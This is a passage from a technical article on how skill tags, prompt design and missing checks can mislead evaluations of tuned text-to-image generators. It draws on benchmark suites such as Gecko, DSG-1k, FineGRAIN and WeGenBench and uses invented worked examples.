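Shared patterns may matter more than errors by the answerer. In a control experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2.1 on prompts that a language model had expanded without seeing any image. AM still rose by 13.2 points, about two thirds of the 19.7-point gain in the matching run with corrections. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on finding the generator's mistakes. The generator may have learned to treat short benchmark prompts like detailed ones, which would benefit users less if they already write detailed prompts.

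The method also gave some images muted colours and plain, light backgrounds, which the researchers attribute to the wording of their instructions. One worked example in those instructions adds "Plain background" to a request for a vase and a candle. Like the simpler scenes that Hong and colleagues noticed, plainer backgrounds could account for a higher counting score, and human ratings wouldn't show this unless the prompts also specified a busy scene.

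## What skill tags miss or mislabel

Tags determine which prompts belong to a slice and what the slice is called. If a tag is wrong, a developer can rate every image correctly and still attribute a change in scores to the wrong skill.

### Wrong labels

Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic tagging behind Gecko(R) is error-prone. Random errors do less harm than one might expect. Suppose tuning lowered scores by 0.10 on prompts that really test counting and raised them by 0.03 on all others. If 10% of the prompts in the counting slice don't test counting, the measured change is:

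0.9 × (−0.10) + 0.1 × 0.03 = −0.087

The wrong labels reduce the measured fall by about an eighth. Noise is a much bigger problem, because the margin of error for a slice of 83 prompts is about 0.05. Even if 30% of the labels were wrong, the measured fall would still be 0.061.

Systematic errors are worse. The instructions for the automatic Gecko metric include a worked example that tags the "a" in "a gecko" as "count", although drawing one gecko barely tests counting. If three quarters of the words in a counting slice were articles like this one, and tuning didn't affect their scores, a loss of 0.10 on the actual number words would lower the slice's average by only 0.025. The same example tags "wearing" as an activity but "holding" as an entity.

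The remedy is cheap, because one person can read 83 prompts in a few minutes. For a larger slice, the developer can check a sample, estimate the share of wrong labels (e) and correct the result:

true change = (measured change − e × change on other prompts) ÷ (1 − e)

The check should come before the scores, so that nobody is tempted to discard the prompts that spoil a result.

Reading the prompts also shows whether a slice's name fits. Of the 173 language complexity prompts in Gecko(S), 116 are paraphrase prompts, including short ones such as "The giraffe feeds the cat" and "The horse looks at the deer". To draw these, a generator has to show who is doing what to whom, which is close to what the action skill tests. A generator's language complexity score could therefore fall mostly because it draws actions worse, even if it handles the 38 long prompts as well as before. Premise 1, that a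 slice tests the skill it is labelled with, would then be false even if every prompt were tagged correctly.

### One prompt, several skills

An image for "three red cups on a shelf" may fail on the number, the colour, the position or the combination of these. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *FineGRAIN*, "Six oval stones", which a rater could mark down for the number or the shape. To address this, they defined 27 narrow failure types based on users' complaints. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand for each type, gave every prompt exactly one tag, and had a person record whether each image contained the failure.

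Narrow tags make a failure easier to interpret, but the prompts also need a suitable difficulty. All five generators scored 0% on the counting prompts, so a developer could not use those prompts to detect whether tuning had made counting worse.

TIFA and DSG-1k tag questions instead of prompts, which locates errors more precisely. If the prompt asks for three red cups on a shelf and the image shows two, only the question about the number gets a "no". This shows that the count is wrong, but not why. The generator may draw three cups reliably when it doesn't also have to colour them and put them on a shelf.

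### Changing one element at a time

Matched prompts, which differ only in the element under test, help to find the reason. In this invented example, a developer has 100 pairs of prompts like the two below and records how often everything in the image is right:

| Prompt | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a cat on a sofa" | 80% | 92% | +12 points |
| "three cats on a sofa" | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
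| second row ÷ first row | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |

A counting slice made up of the second kind of prompt would show a gain of six points, all of it from drawing cats and sofas better, because asking for three cats halves the success rate in both versions. The claim that tuning improved counting would therefore fail premise 4, that the change comes from the named skill.

Subtracting instead of dividing would give a different wrong answer. Scores rose 12 points on the plain prompts and six on the counting prompts, so counting would look six points worse. Division suits this case because an image with a missing sofa fails under either kind of prompt.

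The method needs a lot of data because it combines four noisy scores. With one image per prompt and 100 pairs, the true ratio for the tuned model alone could be anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.62.

Four prompts can also test whether combining two requests adds difficulty. Suppose the generator succeeds 90% of the time with a cup on a shelf, 54% with three cups and 81% with a red cup. Asking for three cups multiplies the success rate by 0.6 and asking for red multiplies it by 0.9, so three red cups should succeed about 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 49% of the time. If the actual figure is 34%, the combination is harder than the two separate effects predict.

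GenEval's prompts are nearly matched. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) describes them as templates filled with randomly sampled objects, colours, numbers and positions, so a prompt for one bench may have no counterpart for three benches. Developers writing new prompts can solve this by using the same objects in every template.

Matched prompts still don't isolate a skill perfectly. Changing one cat on a sofa to three tests counting, but the extra cats also need more room. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that an extra word can even make a request easier by removing some ambiguity, as in "a red strawberry" rather than "a strawberry". Averaging over many objects and scenes reduces the influence of any one odd pair.

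### Estimating all the tags together

If each prompt carries every tag that applies to it, a regression can separate the skills without new prompts. For two skills, the equation is:

change on a prompt = a + b₁ × (1 if it tests counting) + b₂ × (1 if it tests position) + noise

The coefficient b₁ estimates how much a counting request alters the change when the position tag stays the same. The next example, also invented, shows why this can matter:

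| Prompts that test | Number | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| counting and position | 80 | +0.05 |
| counting only | 20 | −0.05 |
| position only | 20 | +0.10 |
| neither | 80 | 0.00 |

The counting slice, which contains the first two rows, rose by 0.03, compared with 0.02 for all other prompts. But prompts with a counting request did 0.05 worse than comparable prompts without one, whether or not they also specified a position. The regression gives −0.05 for counting and +0.10 for position, so the counting slice rose only because most of its prompts also tested position.

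The estimate is less precise than a simple comparison because the two tags often occur together. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin of error on the −0.05 estimate is about 0.09, so 200 prompts would not be enough to establish the loss. If two tags always occurred together, no amount of data would separate their effects. The equation also assumes that the effects are additive, so a developer who suspects that combining the skills adds difficulty should include a term for prompts with both tags.

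The published Gecko(S) labels don't allow this analysis because they give each prompt only one skill. Eldesokey and colleagues' fuller tagging of Gecko prompts would allow it, but it covers only 43 prompts, which is far too few. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is better suited, with 2,000 general prompts tagged by hand and an average of about 2.7 tags each.

### Length, source and style

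Skills also differ in the kind of prompt that tests them. Every generator Liang and colleagues tested did much better on short prompts, often scoring 1.0 to 1.7 points above its own average. DSG-1k's relation prompts are lists of bare facts, and Cho and colleagues' raters scored the three generators at 27% to 33% on them, compared with 59% to 66% on the whole suite. The strange style may explain part of the gap, so the low scores don't prove that relations are unusually hard.

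Prompt length can determine which slices change between two versions of a generator, although it can't create a difference by itself because both versions receive the same prompts. Suppose tuning lowers scores by 0.10 on long prompts and raises them by 0.02 on short ones, regardless of what the prompts ask for. A written-text slice with 60 long and 20 short prompts would fall by 0.07, while a colour slice with 20 long and 60 short prompts would fall by 0.01. The developer might conclude that tuning made the generator worse at writing text, when the actual problem was with long prompts of every kind.

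There are two ways to deal with this:

- **Matching.** For each text prompt, find a prompt from the same source, with about the same number of words and requirements, that asks for no written text. Subtract its change from the text prompt's change, then average the differences.
- **Adjustment.** Add length, number of requirements and source to the regression. This uses all the prompts but depends on the equation having roughly the right form.

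If every text-rendering prompt came from one dataset and no other prompt did, evaluators could not separate the effect of the skill from the effect of the source, so skills and sources need to overlap. DSG-1k's question categories help because its spatial questions cover prompts from many sources. GenEval 2 makes it easy to match prompts by number of requirements because it has 100 prompts at each level from 3 to 10, as Wu and colleagues describe.

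Adjusting scores for the length of the whole prompt can also remove part of the skill being measured. In a separate test by Hayes and colleagues, the average success rate for written text fell from 52% with three tokens (words or parts of words) to 14% with ten and zero with fifty. The length of the requested text is part of what makes writing hard, so it makes more sense to adjust only for the length of the rest of the prompt.

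The same problem affects comparisons between languages. Liang and colleagues report lower alignment scores for Chinese prompts than for English ones across all models. But they sampled the two sets separately to reflect how each group of users writes, and the Chinese set has many more portraits and cultural subjects. The gap could come from the content of the prompts as well as from the language. Comparing the same prompts in translation would be a fairer test.

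### What counts as an attribute

Even correct tags can be hard to compare, because each suite divides prompts differently. The table applies the suites' definitions and examples to a prompt for three wet red dogs standing beside a sign that reads "OPEN":

| Element | TIFA | DSG-1k | Gecko(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "three" | counting | attribute: count | counting |
| "wet" | attribute | attribute: state | no clear place |
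| "red" | colour | attribute: colour | colour |
| "standing" | activity | attribute: state | action |
| "OPEN" | no category | attribute: text rendering | text rendering |

All five elements are attributes in DSG-1k, where an action has to link two things. In TIFA, only "wet" is an attribute, and Gecko(S) has no skill called "attribute". So depending on the suite, a reported improvement in attributes could mean that a generator got better at writing and counting, or it could be unrelated to both.

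In DSG-1k, the attribute score depends mostly on questions about states and colours, which make up 930 and 427 of the 2,251 attribute questions. Only 190 are about number and 110 about written text. If tuning raised the state and colour scores by six points, lowered the number and text scores by ten, and left the rest unchanged, the attribute score would still rise by 2.3 points.

Finer categories don't fully separate skills if they belong to several broad ones. Hayes and colleagues list counting under both "attribute" and "count", so a change in counting performance would affect both scores. They also say that earlier suites have only coarse categories, but Gecko has 36 sub-skills.

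Developers can avoid most of this confusion by reporting the narrowest labels. To compare suites, they should first assign each question in those suites to one shared list of skills, because matching category names is not enough.

### Failures that no question covers

Questions written from a prompt check only what the prompt mentions. For the prompt "a cat on a sofa", an image with a five-legged cat or an added dog could pass every question.

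Some results in *FineGRAIN* show that faithfulness on one point reveals little about the rest of an image. People judged Stable Diffusion 3 Medium correct on 97% of prompts about putting colours on the right objects, and Flux on 93%. But Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored only 7% on anatomical accuracy and 0% on moving people, while Flux scored 53% and 79%. With about 30 prompts per category, the colour difference could easily be noise, but the anatomy differences could not.

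Unrequested text is another example. Liang and colleagues tested Ernie-Image-Turbo with and without automatic prompt enhancement, which rewrites the user's request before the generator sees it. They measured two things:

- **recall**, the share of requested characters that appeared
- **precision**, the share of characters in the image that were correct and requested

Recall was 0.86 with and without enhancement, but precision fell from 0.71 to 0.61 with it. The researchers note that enhancement can add text nobody asked for. A rater who checked only for the requested words would probably have seen no difference.

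Loss of variety doesn't show up in single images. Suppose the base model draws eight cats on sofas, of which three are tabby, two black, two white and one ginger. Two of these images chosen at random have an 82% chance of showing cats of different colours. If the tuned model draws seven ginger cats and one black one, the chance is 25%, even though all 16 images are correct on the prompt's questions.

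A uniform look can go unnoticed in the same way. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a study of self-improving generators, used a vision-language model to measure visual styles that the prompts had not requested. The model answered the same four yes/no questions about every test image, so its answers could reveal a style that had spread across unrelated prompts.

A developer could add these checks to any of the three suites:

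| Failure | What to add |
|---|---|
| distorted bodies or objects | raters mark malformed areas in every image, whatever its tag |
| added objects or text | raters list prominent things that the prompt did not request |
| loss of variety | raters see eight images per prompt together and group those that look alike |
| uniform glossy look | the same questions for every image, such as "Does the skin look like plastic?", on prompts that specify no style |

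An unrequested object isn't always a fault, since every picture needs something in the background. The useful figure is how much the rate of such objects changes from the base model to the tuned one. If dogs appear in 2% of the base model's cat pictures and 20% of the tuned model's, tuning has made the generator add dogs more often.

An automatic quality score is a weak substitute for these checks. Liang and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two images for each of 2,000 prompts. ImageReward ranked such pairs correctly 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, and HPSv3 60%. Liang and colleagues' own method reached 63%. It compares each image with reference images at six levels of quality, and an image whose structure is worse than the level 3 references can't score above level 2, however attractive it is. This cap stops good lighting from compensating for a deformed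 hand, which an average would allow. *DynEval* (2026) also assesses faithfulness and quality together, to catch failures that existing evaluators miss or score inconsistently.

### Finer suites and adaptive prompts

Newer suites name more kinds of failure, so a failure is less likely to lack a tag. WeGenBench has 4,000 prompts, half for general images and half for written text, with equal numbers in Chinese and English. Each general prompt has tags, one of 16 scenarios, such as food or architecture, and one of five difficulty levels. The suite has nearly 18,000 yes/no questions about the general prompts.

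Its results for two versions of Qwen-Image show the value of the finer labels:

| Measure | Qwen-Image | Qwen-Image-2512 |
|---|---|---|
| questions passed, all general prompts | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| questions passed, complex actions | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| text accuracy, handwriting | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| text accuracy, complex layouts | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| text accuracy, Chinese and English mixed | 0.41 | 0.69 |

The writing score improved greatly, while the general score hardly changed. Liang and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to reward tuning, and automatic judges produced all the scores. Their comparison with human judgements covered whole general prompts rather than individual tags, so it can't show which tags the judges score inaccurately.

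Even detailed tags can miss a narrow weakness. When a prompt asked for a white tennis ball, GPT-Image-2 drew the usual yellow-green one. In the results for colour-tagged prompts, this would be one failure among hundreds of successes, although the same error may occur with most objects that have a strongly expected colour.

Adaptive suites choose new prompts as the test proceeds. In *Multi-Modal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025) had a model write a prompt, score the resulting image and write the next prompt. The next prompt gained at least two elements if the score was above 0.8 and became half as complex if it was below 0.2. With 20 prompts per generator, the method ranked eight generators much as a fixed suite of 1,600 prompts did.

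Ranking eight generators is easier than detecting a change in one skill, and 20 prompts are too few to split by skill. Adaptive testing also gives the base model and the tuned model different prompts, so their scores before and after tuning aren't directly comparable. A developer can avoid this problem by running the adaptive search on both models, pooling all the prompts, and testing both models on the whole pool with new images.

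### Searching for failures without a name

Other methods look for failures directly. FailureAtlas, by Chen and colleagues, searches combinations of 758 things and 437 attributes:

1. The search starts with each thing alone, such as "dog".
2. The generator draws 25 images, and a vision-language model answers multiple-choice questions about what they show.
3. If fewer than 80% of the answers are right, the combination counts as a failure and the search goes no further down that branch.
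4. Otherwise, the search adds an attribute, as in "jumping dog", and repeats the test, up to two attributes.

Stopping at the first failure keeps the description short. If a generator can't draw a screwdriver, the method doesn't also report that it can't draw a red one. This addresses premise 4, because a missing object can't be mistaken for a colour failure.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 162 of the 758 things when tested on each one alone, and SDXL Turbo failed on 91. With up to two attributes, the search found 247,430 failures in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 in SDXL Turbo. SDXL Turbo passed more of the early tests, so the search tried more than twice as many combinations on it, and its higher count doesn't mean it is the worse model.

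Many of the failures are narrower than any skill tag. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one, but could draw tomatoes in some other unusual colours, such as purple. Flux often failed to draw a grey camera, although it succeeded with other colours. SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane when asked for a paper helicopter.

A search this large also produces false alarms. If each image either passes or fails, a combination that the generator gets right 90% of the time has about a 3% chance of scoring below 80% in 25 images. Among 10,000 such combinations, about 330 would look like failures. Retesting those with 25 new images each would leave about 11.

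Generating new images doesn't correct the judge model's mistakes, however. The model agreed with people on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes. If it regularly misjudges one attribute, it can report the same false failure for hundreds of objects, so people should check a sample for each attribute. The method also tests only one kind of object at a time, so it can't detect when a generator swaps the colours of a cat and a dog.

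FailureAtlas still checks only what the prompt requests. To find unrequested changes between model versions, a developer can compare the two sets of images without a list of questions. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) describes an early method of this kind. It reports that Stable Diffusion 2 images had more vibrant, contrasting colours than version 1 images and more often had a frame or white border. These differences were found in images generated from PartiPrompts and also appeared with prompts from another source.

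Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, looked for differences between two generators' images and the kinds of prompt that trigger each difference. A vision-language model compares the generators' images for the same prompts and lists features more common in one set. A similarity score then tests each feature over many prompts. A language model describes the prompts that produce the feature, writes new prompts to test that description, and revises it.

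The method found that the generator PixArt added flames to images for prompts about strong emotions, and wet streets to images for prompts about loneliness. PixArt also drew older men for traditional professions. Questions based on the prompts would not have covered these additions, and an overall count of unrequested objects might have missed their link to particular subjects.

Dunlap and colleagues compared separately built generators, but their method needs only two sets of images made from the same prompts, so a developer could also use it to compare a base model with its tuned version. The method searches for features that are more common in the first set, so finding both what tuning added and what it removed requires running it twice, with the sets swapped. Each feature it finds is a candidate for a new tag, which needs its own prompts and human ratings before anyone reports a change.
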